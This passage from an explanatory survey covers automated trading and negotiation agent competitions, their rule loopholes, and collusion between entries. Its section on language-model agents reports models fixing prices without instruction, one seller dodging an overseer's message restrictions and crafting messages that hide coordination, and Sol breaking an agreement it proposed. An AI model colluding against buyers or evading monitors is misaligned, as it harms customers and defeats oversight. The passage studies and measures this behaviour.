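This may partly reflect how they set up the analysis. Every agent did badly against copies of itself, since copies make the same forecasts and try to buy the same parts on the same days. The analysis entered agents in pairs, so each one always faced a copy, which never happened in the tournament. Facing a copy hurt PhantAgent least. The simulations also disabled TacTex's ability to learn from one game to the next, which it had used in the tournament. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but add that a tournament may give too little weight to how agents do against copies of themselves.

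Estimating payoffs from noisy games adds further error, and entrants may never reach an equilibrium in a tournament that lasts a few weeks.

### Letting the analysis find new strategies

Later researchers partly automated the search for strategies that nobody had thought of. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* credits much of the recent interest in the method to policy space response oracles (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. PSRO starts with a few strategies and finds an equilibrium of the empirical game between them. It then trains a new strategy, usually by reinforcement learning, to do as well as possible against that equilibrium. It adds the new strategy to the set and repeats the process.

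In the 2003 case, PSRO would start from the aggressive and baseline strategies and search for a strategy that beats a field in which 82 per cent of agents are aggressive. It might find preemption this way, but only if training happened to try an extremely large order.

A plain payoff table also leaves out the order of events. It records what an agent with a backup plan earned in 2004, but not that the plan took effect only once the agent was blocked. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) builds on a version of the method that stores the empirical game as a tree of successive moves. With a tree, researchers can check whether a strategy still makes sense at each point in the game, given what the player knows by then.

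Rule design has also become more automatic. In *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2020), Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, whose group includes designers of SCML, use a search method called Bayesian optimisation to decide which rule settings to simulate next, so they don't have to test every setting. The Michigan team had needed six months to test five storage charges.

*Game of Phones* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents. One model plays a phone scammer, and another plays a "baiter" who tries to limit the scammer's gains. The payoff table comes from their simulated conversations, because nobody could say in advance how well one line of talk would do against another. The study treats a model as having learned to play well if its mix of strategies comes close to the equilibrium. This test works best against a strong opponent, because a model may earn more against a weak one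 by departing from the equilibrium, and the test would count that against it.

*CoopEval* (2026) treats each language model as a strategy. Two players each choose a model to play for them in social dilemmas, where each player is tempted to act selfishly although both would do better by cooperating, and the paper tabulates what the players earn. This resembles the analysis of complete TAC agents, and it can help someone decide which model to use.

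Language models can also carry out the analysis. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) describes one version in which a model does every step and another in which an expert guides it. The expert can correct the model's choice of strategies. For a shared fishery, for example, the model might include only "high" and "low" catches, and the expert could change this to allow any amount in between. In the guided version, standard software also calculates the equilibria.

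*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) puts a language model inside the PSRO loop, where it writes each new strategy as a readable program. The best version scored 25.2 ± 20.3 on a measure of how much a set of opponents could exploit it (lower is better), while a baseline language-model agent with 70 billion parameters scored 45.8. The 20.6-point improvement is about the size of the stated uncertainty.

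The study also tested showing the model only the opponents used in the current equilibrium. Often this was just the newest program, so the model likely produced a strategy that beat that one opponent and did poorly against the others.

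## What other loopholes did entrants find, and when did using one count as cheating?

An exploit is a strategy that profits from a flaw in a game's rules, scoring or software rather than from the skill the game was meant to test. Early buying in the 2003 supply-chain game is the best-documented case, but entrants had already found others in the first TAC.

### Waiting for the last moment

In 2000 the hotel auctions could run for the whole 15-minute game. Agents had good reason to bid late, because they could not withdraw a bid and an early one showed rivals what they wanted. The organisers knew this problem from the Santa Fe tournament. To encourage early bids, they made each hotel auction close early if it received no bids for a random length of time.

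Wellman and colleagues report that this failed. Agents kept the auctions open by raising their bids by tiny amounts at regular intervals, which counted as activity, and saved their serious bids for the end. According to Stone and Greenwald, most agents bid early only if the price had not moved recently or was low enough to be a bargain. The price of a room typically rose slowly for most of the game and then jumped near the end. Nobody had time to respond to the final bids, so the auction worked much like a sealed-bid auction.

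Agents put off buying flights too, since waiting cost nothing on average in 2000. The main danger was a slow network delivering the order after the game ended. A cautious agent might average its three longest bidding cycles (the time it took to calculate and send its bids) and buy its flights when twice that time remained. Most agents also offered more than the current fare, often the maximum of $600, so that a last-second price rise would not invalidate the order. They still paid only the current fare. They bought between five minutes and 30 seconds before the end.

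None of this broke a rule, so the organisers changed the rules for 2001. One hotel auction, chosen at random, closed after four minutes, and another closed every minute until the last closed after eleven. Tiny bids no longer kept auctions open, and any auction might be the next to close, so agents needed a serious bid in all of them. The organisers also made airfares tend to rise, with upward pressure that grew during the game at a rate that differed by flight.

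Agents behaved differently as a result. In the 2001 final, Urlaub01 bought its flights 46 seconds into the game on average, livingagents and CaiserSose after about a minute, and ATTac after about two. TacsMan, which deliberated longer, took more than four minutes of the twelve-minute game. Agents still bid late on a smaller scale, spending most of each minute calculating and sending their hotel bids just before it ended. But each time an auction closed, they now learned its final price while they could still change their other plans.

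Power TAC also used a random ending. From day 56 of the simulation, every simulated hour had a 1 in 121 chance of being the last, so a broker could not plan a final move (Ketter, Collins and de Weerdt, 2016, *The 2016 Power Trading Agent Competition*).

### Using the rules of an electricity market

Power TAC's organisers kept unusually good records of what went wrong. Their *Release History* lists the changes in each version of the software, often with the reason.

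Several of these changes concern tariffs, which could include a payment when a customer joined and a penalty for leaving early. The designers foresaw that a broker might attract customers with a good tariff and then move them to a worse one. Power TAC's *Tariff Market* explains that customers whom a broker moves to a new tariff can leave it without penalty.

In 2014 brokers could charge customers a sign-up fee, but the organisers had to disable these fees during that year's competition because brokers were using them "to abuse customers". For 2015 the organisers made customers spread the fee over a much shorter period when comparing tariffs, and made brokers refund it if they cancelled the tariff. Presumably the fee had looked small over a long contract, and brokers had then cancelled the contract and kept the money. A €30 fee costs about 8 cents a day over a year, but €3 a day if the broker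 cancels after ten days. The organisers also stopped brokers from collecting early-withdrawal penalties on tariffs that the brokers themselves had cancelled, though it is unclear whether any broker had made money this way.

Penalties for customers who chose to leave remained legal. AgentUDE, the 2014 winner, offered the cheapest tariff on the market with such a penalty, which provoked rivals into undercutting it. When customers left for the cheaper offers, they paid AgentUDE the penalty. Tariff fees made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of its income. Real electricity contracts also contain these penalties, so it is hard to call this an exploit.

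The organisers studied one flaw in more depth. Brokers bought electricity in a wholesale market up to 24 hours ahead, and a balancing market covered any shortfall. In 2015 the balancing market charged 1.1 times the highest wholesale price for that hour, plus a small amount that rose with the total shortfall. The organisers meant this premium to make buying ahead always cheaper.

Ansarin, Ketter and Collins, in *Analyzing and improving the energy balancing market*, explain why running short of power was often cheaper for a broker than buying enough. Each further unit in the wholesale market came from a more expensive supplier. In an invented example, the highest price so far for some hour is €40 per megawatt-hour and the cheapest remaining offer is €60. A broker that still needs power can pay €60 now or run short and pay about €44. Brokers could see the unfilled offers, so they could predict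 when running short would be cheaper.

The organisers discovered this while preparing the 2016 game, when they were trying to find out why brokers hardly ever offered their customers' flexible demand, such as electric car charging, to the balancing market. The logs of all 230 games in the 2015 finals showed that brokers were buying too little power. Together they were short by 4.1 megawatt-hours in an average hour, more than a tenth of net demand, and brokers that balanced supply and demand well earned little or no extra profit.

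Ansarin and colleagues judged the brokers' behaviour rational and looked for a better price. They calculated what the missing power would have cost at the last opportunity to buy it in the wholesale market. The premium price would have had to be about 2.5 times as high for buying ahead to be at least as cheap in 95 per cent of cases. The organisers made balancing much more expensive for 2016.

A new problem that year was that a broker could corner the wholesale market by buying so much power that others had to accept its price. For the final round, the organisers capped each broker's share of the market and limited sellers' margins. They regarded the cap as an artificial fix for a design flaw, which was that the simulated city was too small a market. In 2017 they added an outside buyer that took about ten times as much energy as the city needed, and lifted the cap.

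In 2018 the organisers closed a loophole involving batteries. A tariff could promise battery owners a payment whenever the balancing market drew power from the battery, and charge them whenever it stored surplus power there. A broker could set a very high payment and a slightly lower charge, which would look attractive to an owner who expected both. It could then offer the battery to the balancing market only for storing power, or ask so much for drawing power that nobody would accept. The owner would pay the charges and never receive the payments. The organisers had the server generate these offers from the tariff, so brokers had to trade at the prices they had promised. Brokers could still advertise unrealistic payments, so two years later the organisers also made battery owners more sceptical of them.

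### Using the scoring formula

In TAC's 2007 market design game, an exchange's score was the sum of the share of traders it attracted, its share of all exchanges' profits, and the share of offers placed with it that led to a trade.

Niu, Cai and colleagues describe MetroCat, an exchange they designed around this formula, in *An Analysis of Entries in the First TAC Market Design Competition*. They did not enter it, because they had built the competition's software, but they included MetroCat's code in the package entrants received.

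MetroCat refused any offer that, judging by recent trades, had less than an even chance of finding a match. It also charged no registration fee, so traders with little hope of trading had no reason to leave, and they still counted towards its share of traders. Suppose 100 traders each make one offer and 60 of them trade, for a success rate of 0.60. If the exchange refuses 36 of the 40 offers that would have failed, the success rate rises to 60 out of 64, or 0.94, even though the same trades take place and all 100 traders still count towards its share.

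In one-on-one games, MetroCat beat all eight of the 2007 entries that Niu's group tested. It scored 0.71 to 0.59 against the champion, IAMwildCAT. The group also ran a simulation in which successful exchanges got more trading days each generation, and by the eighth generation MetroCat had all the trading days. Niu and colleagues conclude that the choice of which offers to accept matters a great deal in market design. That choice did affect the score here, but the scoring formula did not measure how much the traders gained. There is also no evidence that the actual entrants won this way.

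A formula can also produce an odd winner when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes a league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances. To win outright, an agent had to outperform D-Brane, a program that plays without negotiating, and then beat all the other entrants. If no agent managed both, the prize went to the agent whose proposals others had accepted most often.

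No agent passed both parts of the main test, so the backup rule decided the result, and Saitama won with 9,091 accepted proposals. Its average game score was 4.88. Oslo A scored 6.68 with only 4,393 accepted proposals, and D-Brane scored 5.56 in the same round without making any deals. Nothing suggests that Saitama's designer was aiming for the backup rule. But no agent had passed the main test in the two previous years either, so an entrant could reasonably have ignored the quality of its deals and maximised their number.

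### Using the software

Some flaws were programming errors. An early version of Power TAC could pay brokers for using the distribution grid instead of charging them. The organisers fixed this before the 2013 competition. In May 2017, shortly before that year's tournament, they found that one group of simulated customers misjudged tariffs with high withdrawal fees, and called this "an exploitable bug with the potential to affect tournament outcomes".

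Other errors caused problems without anyone exploiting them. A defective broker crashed the server during the 2015 final round, and the organisers finished the round on a repaired version of the server. After the 2018 tournament, they discovered that some payments had gone in the wrong direction. They recalculated the results from the game records and found that no broker's rank changed.

It isn't always clear whether a flaw is in the software or the rules. A broker that profits from a simulated customer's bad judgement may be exploiting a bug, or just a customer that is easily misled. In 2015, for instance, a tariff could offer customers a bonus for leaving early but set a minimum term too short for them to leave before it ended. Customers still counted the bonus as a benefit. The organisers reprogrammed them to ignore bonuses they could never collect, and to leave promptly whenever they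 could collect one.

Another borderline case arose in ANAC's 2019 human-agent league, where agents bargained with people through a web page. The agent Dona changed the page to tell people to answer its questions with emoji buttons, and another agent, Draft, made them state their preferences in a fixed order. People complied, and the two agents had the best results in the league. The organisers found the idea interesting and let the results stand, but decided to fix the format in advance for the next contest.

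### Where organisers drew the line

Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), agents may mislead their opponents and even earn points for it, but exploiting bugs in the code violates "the spirit of fair play" and leads to disqualification. As in 2011, agents must not store anything between negotiations, although they meet the same opponents several times. The ANAC board judges doubtful cases, and teams must submit their source code, which presumably makes violations easier to find.

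A rule about the spirit of the game lets the board deal with tricks that nobody foresaw, but entrants cannot always know beforehand what the board will consider a bug.

In 2016, Power TAC let brokers use what they had learned in earlier games of the same round, which ANAC forbids. Brokers could not use the server's logs or the public game viewer during a round, because these revealed rivals' private information, but teams could study the logs between rounds. The rules also banned collusion and entering under two identities. A single official, the game master, decided on disqualifications, and a broker that seemed "purposely disruptive to other brokers" could be eliminated in the seeding round. Deep Maize might have been eliminated under such a rule in 2003, when it tried to block its rivals' orders.

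Despite these differences, organisers usually let the results stand if a strategy used the published rules, then changed the rules afterwards. They reserved disqualification mainly for agents that used bugs or forbidden information, or that worked together. This seems fair, because every entrant can look for weaknesses in the rules, whereas a bug may be known only to the team that found it.

### Should a rule exploit stand?

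Power TAC's designers had a strong reason to tolerate rule exploits. They built the game partly because of market failures such as the California electricity crisis of 2000, and they wanted to see how self-interested traders might damage a market before anyone introduced it in the real world. Ansarin and colleagues add that when one research group writes the whole simulation, it can't easily be sure it has considered every way to exploit the market. The balancing price resembled one used in Scandinavia, so its weakness may interest people who design real markets. A ban would also have been hard to enforce, because demand is uncertain and a broker that runs short may simply have made a bad forecast.

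The organisers had added electric cars and forklift trucks for 2015, partly so that brokers could use their batteries to balance the grid. Only one of the eleven brokers, CrocodileAgent, offered any such capacity to the balancing market, because power from that market was too cheap for most to find this worthwhile. The tournament therefore exposed a bad price but showed very little about how well brokers could manage flexible demand. Early buying had done similar harm to the supply-chain game.

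If a flaw could also occur in a real market, letting teams exploit it for one season and then fixing the rule is a reasonable compromise. Organisers gain less by tolerating a programming error that makes customers misread a tariff. The timing of a fix also matters, because when the organisers disabled sign-up fees in 2014 and capped market shares in 2016, they protected the games still to come but took an advantage away from any team that had found it by reading the rules carefully.

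SCML's organisers tried to separate the search for flaws from the main contest. In 2019 they ran a sabotage track, in which agents aimed to minimise everyone else's profits. Aydoğan and colleagues say it was meant to find design problems that an agent could exploit to block trade. Only two agents ran in it, compared with six in the main track, and the organisers' report does not mention any flaw that either agent found. Perhaps few teams wanted to spend months building a sabotage agent, while anyone trying to win the main prize already had a reason to look for loopholes.

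## What happens when entries collude?

Agents collude when they act together to raise their gains at the expense of others. Power TAC banned collusion, and SCML's main tracks run at most one copy of an agent in each simulation. The organisers of a 2004 tournament instead invited researchers to enter several programs each. A group from the University of Southampton entered 112, most of them designed to give up points to a few of the others.

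### A team built around its leader

The tournament was a rerun of two that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe how they designed the Southampton entry. The game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in each round were as follows, with player A's first.

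| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, players can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both of Axelrod's tournaments.

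In a match of 200 rounds, two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each. A program that always defects against a constant cooperator earns 1,000, but most opponents soon stop cooperating. Southampton avoided this by entering programs that could recognise their teammates. Each program opened with a fixed series of moves that served as a code word, one for a team's leader and another for ordinary members. Once a member recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Members cooperated with each other and defected against everyone else.

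Ignoring the opening moves, each member gave its leader about 1,000 points and gave any outsider at most 200. Southampton entered four teams of 28, so a leader with 27 helpers would gain about

27 × (1,000 − 200) = 21,600 points

on an outsider that did equally well against all other opponents.

Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports the scores from the standard-rules league of 223 programs. Southampton took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, while the best outsider scored 100,611. Slany and Kienreich were not sure whether all 112 Southampton programs worked as one group. The scores suggest they didn't, because a leader with more than a hundred helpers should have been over 80,000 points ahead.

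In a second league, a small share of moves went wrong at random. This noise hurts tit-for-tat, because one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations. Noise could also garble a code word, so Southampton used error-correcting codes, which remain recognisable when a few moves are wrong. Once teammates had recognised each other, they could ignore accidents. Rogers and colleagues say their leader beat the best competing program by 13 per cent, apparently in this league.

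### Was it a fair win?

The University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* quotes team member Nick Jennings as saying that the team's solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". But the winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

Rogers and colleagues simulated tournaments in which a leader and four helpers played against 18 standard programs, with one move in ten going wrong. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.22 for the best outsider and 2.10 for an ordinary tit-for-tat program. A member of the team won 96 per cent of the tournaments. Southampton had therefore shown that helpers are valuable, but not that its strategy worked better against programs outside the team.

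People debated at the time whether this was cheating. Slany and Kienreich, who weren't neutral because they had entered colluding groups of their own, thought it wasn't, since the organisers had clearly said they would allow cooperating programs. *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004) described the result on a blog, where the economist John Quiggin commented that the claim to have won depended on how one measured winning. A team's average score, for instance, could give a different answer from its best score. In the noisy simulations the team would have won on either measure, because its members did so well with each other. Without noise, programs that sacrifice themselves generally score poorly, so the objection is stronger there.

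Slany and Kienreich had a different complaint. They submitted a leader with more than 10,000 numbered clones, but the organisers ran only one clone. They calculate that with 100 more helpers, their best leader would have scored 196,291 points to Southampton's 137,057. Southampton broke no rule, but the number of programs the organisers let each team run probably mattered more than how well anyone played.

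For 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. More teams then submitted groups of colluding programs, and members of different groups took three of the top four places in the league without noise. Slany and Kienreich's leader program won that league with 20 helpers, and Southampton won the noisy league again.

Other researchers proposed removing the lowest-scoring program after each round robin, expecting the helpers to go first. Rogers and colleagues tested this with noise and found that the helpers usually ranked just behind their leader. In the version that removed the program with the lowest total score so far, a leader with at least two helpers won every tournament.

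### Innocent programs can look guilty

The 2005 organisers also ran a league that allowed only one entry per team. That rule works only if organisers know who really submitted each entry. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich submitted colluding programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and apparently nobody noticed.

Slany and Kienreich then had trouble identifying collusion themselves. APavlov won the one-entry league, just ahead of their own OmegaTitForTat. Two of the lowest-scoring programs had kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected, much as Southampton's helpers had done for their leaders. But the same two programs had also done this for OmegaTitForTat, and Slany and Kienreich knew they had not arranged it. Both leading programs tried to repair cooperation after a mistake, and the moves they used had evidently triggered this one-sided cooperation by accident.

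Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general method can tell from the code of any two programs whether they will collude. A program could be written to help another only after it finishes some calculation, and no method can determine for every calculation whether it will finish. This matters less in a tournament with time limits, where organisers can run the programs and see what they do. The APavlov case is more troubling in practice, because anyone could inspect the moves and still not tell whether somebody had planned them.

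### A separate track for collusion

SCML's organisers gave collusion its own track in 2019. Each team's agent ran several factories at once, and the rules let its copies work together, for example to corner the market. Aydoğan and colleagues report that six agents took part that year. Under the rules in *Supply Chain Management League (std-collusion)* (Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2023), a simulation could include two to four copies of each agent. Entrants did not know the number in advance, though it seems to have usually been three.

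The organisers had to change the scoring twice. In 2020 they scored every factory separately and compared agents by their median score. Suppose an agent's three factories would normally earn 10 each. If one takes a loss of 40 so that the other two can earn 20 each, the median rises from 10 to 20 while the total falls from 30 to zero. SCML (2021) calls this "median-pumping". From 2021 the organisers added the factories' money together before calculating profit, so sacrificing one factory raised an agent's score only if it raised the factories' combined profit.

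M4, by Kazuki Komori of the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, won both the collusion track and the standard track in 2021, scoring 383 in the first and 167 in the second. Charlies Agent was runner-up in both, with 87 in the collusion track and 3 in the standard track. Copies of an agent working together may well explain the higher collusion scores, but rivals in that track had copies too, so the two tracks aren't directly comparable.

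As SCML (2022) explains, the organisers then switched to a score that measures the gain from collusion itself:

collusion score = score with three factories together − average score with one factory alone

Each agent first ran all three factories. It then ran a different one of them in each of three repeats of the same market, while agents from outside the competition ran the other two. If an agent scored 0.30 with all three factories and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 with one, its collusion score would be 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. Trading skill alone doesn't raise this score, because it raises both terms. An agent could still inflate the difference by playing badly when it had only one factory, so the rules treated deliberate underperformance as cheating.

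The organisers had little chance to use the new score. Two agents entered the collusion track in 2022, but that year's published results don't include the track. SCML (2023) lists one collusion result, a score of 29 for Komori's new agent, M5. The scoring had not changed, so the 29 should be what M5 gained by running its factories together, though the unit is unclear. SCML lists no later collusion results. The organisers don't seem to have announced why they dropped the track, but there was little reason to continue a contest with only one ranked agent.

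### Price agreements between language models

The Southampton programs and the SCML copies colluded because their designers had planned it, but language-model agents can reach an agreement that nobody planned, particularly if they can message each other.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers trade an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to buyers, and every agent could trade one lot a round. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ran all ten agents, with instructions to maximise profit. The sellers could message each other once a round in some sessions and not at all in others. Their instructions did not suggest fixing prices.

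The researchers also tried two kinds of pressure on sellers that could send messages. In some sessions, a chief executive warned the sellers to keep their profit margins healthy or face being "decommissioned". In others, an overseer read the messages and could restrict them to five characters if it found collusion.

| Sellers' situation | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
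| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and chief executive's warning | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and warning | $96.16 | $450 |

When the sellers could send messages, they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices. Another language model rated their private reasoning and also found more signs of coordination. Yet their total profit was lower. The averages imply roughly 43 sales per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so the sellers seem to have lost more from fewer sales than they gained from higher prices. The evidence on prices and profits is weak, because there were only ten sessions of each kind and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap.

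The chief executive's warning had a much clearer effect on prices. But the sellers also learned from it that management was tracking their average sale price, which gave each seller a reason to hold out for more on its own. The overseer reduced coordination when there was no such warning. Some sellers whose messages it had restricted still tried to coordinate, for instance by sending a single downward arrow.

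Agrawal and colleagues count prices above $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as higher than competitive. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, so a price of $96 could reflect hard bargaining rather than collusion.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used a market with a clearer benchmark, a single price of $2.00 at which supply equals demand. It repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, whose values and costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. The agents could see each other's offers but could not send messages. Each model played ten times.

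| Traders | Average price in the fifth round | Spread of prices around $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | $2.03 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% |

People had settled at the competitive price, but none of the models did. Their prices were sometimes above it and sometimes below. The models mostly changed their offers by one cent at a time, and Agrawal and colleagues had treated one-cent price cuts as a possible sign that sellers were signalling to each other. Struski and colleagues warn that neither these small steps nor high prices are good evidence of collusion until researchers know how the same models behave when they aren't colluding.

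In other simulations, it is clearer that the agents agreed on prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, run by Andon Labs, language models operate competing vending machines and can email each other. In July 2026 the competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, the models knew their rivals were AIs but not which ones, because they had human pseudonyms.

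Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Undercutting by a cent barely reduces a seller's 65-cent margin and may win most of its rivals' customers. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, though we can't tell from one round how much the broken agreement contributed.

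Agents have colluded in other settings too. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize* describes an earlier contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices and bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in its Arena contest, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models that could message each other negotiated price floors in eight-round auctions, again without any prompt suggesting it.

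### Agreement, coordination or similarity?

Sellers can arrive at the same high price without agreeing on it. They may coordinate tacitly, for example by matching each other's increases and punishing anyone who undercuts. Or they may run on the same model and reach the same price by the same reasoning. Similar models can hurt buyers just as much, but banning messages between sellers wouldn't help.

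An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by rerunning the same market with less contact between the sellers. If only one explanation holds, the reduced contact should affect the high price as follows.

| Cause of the high price | Messages off | Messages off and rivals' prices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Falls | Falls |
| Tacit coordination | Stays high | Falls |
| Similar models | Stays high | Stays high |

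SCML's collusion score relied on the same kind of comparison. Reading the messages also helps, but it can't replace this comparison. Someone reading Sol's emails would have seen an agreement that Sol was already breaking. One seller under Agrawal and colleagues' overseer planned a message that would sound out the others without looking like price fixing.

Hiding prices works best where sellers post them, as on a vending machine. In a double auction, traders need to see the current offers, so hiding them would change the game. An evaluator could instead make one seller cut its price for a few rounds. If the others punish the cut and then return to the old price together, they are probably coordinating.

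Mixing models is another way to look for similarity. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the average price was $91.44 when GPT-4.1 ran all five sellers and $88.63 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. If each model merely had its own pricing habits, three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers should average about

0.6 × 91.44 + 0.4 × 88.63 = $90.32.

The actual average was $89.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $87.82 to $90.97. Habit alone could explain that result, but the interval is too wide to rule out coordination.

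## Which strategies emerged in negotiation contests, and what happened when deception was scored?

A negotiator mainly has to decide how much to concede and when. ANAC's entrants tried many strategies, first with agents that could only exchange offers and later with agents that also bargained with people. In 2026 the organisers began to award points for misleading the other side.

### When to give way

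An agent that never lowers its demands may end up without a deal, while one that lowers them quickly will get a poor deal. The simplest strategies rely on the clock alone. The agent decides beforehand how much utility it will demand at each moment, whatever its opponent does. If *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, a common rule is

target(*t*) = 1 − *t*^(1/*e*).

The parameter *e* controls the timing. Negotiation researchers call an agent with a large *e* a Conceder and one with a small *e* Boulware, after an American executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers.

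| Share of time gone | Boulware (*e* = 0.2) | Linear (*e* = 1) | Conceder (*e* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Suppose two of these agents divide a single prize and agree as soon as their targets add up to 1. A Boulware and a Conceder agree after 70 per cent of the allotted time, and the Boulware gets 0.84 of the prize. Two Conceders split it evenly after 25 per cent of the time, while two Boulwares do so only after 87 per cent.

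Delay matters if the prize loses value over time. With the 2011 laptop scenario's discount factor of 0.424, the agents would earn the following payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B is a Boulware | B is a Conceder |
|---|---|---|
| **A is a Boulware** | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.46, 0.09 |
| **A is a Conceder** | 0.09, 0.46 | 0.40, 0.40 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, with holding out in place of defecting. Most ANAC scenarios were more forgiving than negotiations over a single prize, because the parties cared about different issues and could often find a deal that suited both.

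### How hard bargainers fared

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, worked out how tough the agents of the first ANAC had been. Their measure starts from the lowest utility an agent ever demanded for itself:

concession rate = (1 − lowest utility demanded) ÷ (1 − own utility from the opponent's favourite deal)

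An agent's concession rate is 0 if it only ever asks for its own favourite deal and 1 if it offers the opponent's favourite. In a 2011 scenario called Nice or Die, for example, the three possible deals were worth 1, 0.3 and 0.16 to an agent, and the last was its opponent's favourite. An agent that went down to the deal worth 0.3 had a concession rate of (1 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.16) = 0.83.

The researchers ran each agent against two fixed opponents. One conceded steadily, with *e* = 1. The other, Hardliner, repeated its favourite offer until time ran out.

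| Agent, in order of its 2010 finish | Concession to the steady conceder | Concession to Hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Nozomi | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| IAMhaggler | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| FSEGA | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent Smith | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The top four agents all conceded little to an opponent that was itself conceding, and Baarslag and colleagues concluded that a successful agent should be competitive, especially against soft opponents. But toughness alone was not enough, since IAMcrazyHaggler was tougher than almost any of the top four and finished sixth of seven. For comparison, the researchers added a simple tit-for-tat negotiator, which conceded 0.42 to the conceder and 0.01 to Hardliner. It returns concessions instead of exploiting them, which probably explains why no 2010 entry resembled it.

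The 2011 results were similar. HardHeaded, the winner, conceded only 0.04 to the steady conceder, less than any other finalist. Baarslag and colleagues found that, across the eight finalists and five simple benchmark strategies, concession rates accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in what agents earned from this opponent. Against Hardliner the relationship was weak and reversed, because an agent could earn something only by giving in. Giving in also gave Hardliner its best possible deal, which is a disadvantage in a tournament where Hardliner is a rival.

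HardHeaded did compromise when it had to, with a concession rate of 0.62 against Hardliner. ValueModelAgent was less flexible and never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7 before discounting. This worked well in the grocery scenario, where it had the best score of any finalist. But it finished last overall, averaging 0.137 in Nice or Die, where the fair deal gave each side 0.3, and only 0.037 in the energy scenario. The finalists' scores differed most in these two scenarios because the parties' interests clashed there, so an agent that did badly in them could hardly make up the loss elsewhere.

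An agent could also concede freely and do well. IAMhaggler2011 came third even though it conceded as much to the steady conceder as a second steady conceder would have.

### What opponent models added

HardHeaded also estimated its opponent's preferences with a frequency model, which counts how often the opponent asks for each value. If an employer has asked for five office days in 18 of its 20 offers but has kept changing the salary, office days probably matter to it more than salary. Among deals about equally good for itself, HardHeaded then offered the one its model rated best for the opponent, so it lost very little if the model was wrong.

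Among the other finalists, BRAMAgent counted only the last ten offers, while Nice Tit-for-Tat kept a range of hypotheses about its opponent's preferences and updated their probabilities after every move. A third, IAMhaggler2011, predicted its opponent's concessions rather than its preferences, and used the forecast to time its own concessions.

It is unclear how much opponent models helped in 2011. TheNegotiator had none, yet its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of three agents ranked near it, two of which modelled their opponents' preferences. Gahboninho, the runner-up, adapted to its opponent's behaviour but proposed random deals above its target utility. Random search worked because two programs could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, and one would eventually suit both sides. Baarslag and colleagues doubted that this was realistic and suggested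 a minimum delay between offers. Opponent models should matter more when agents exchange only a few dozen messages.

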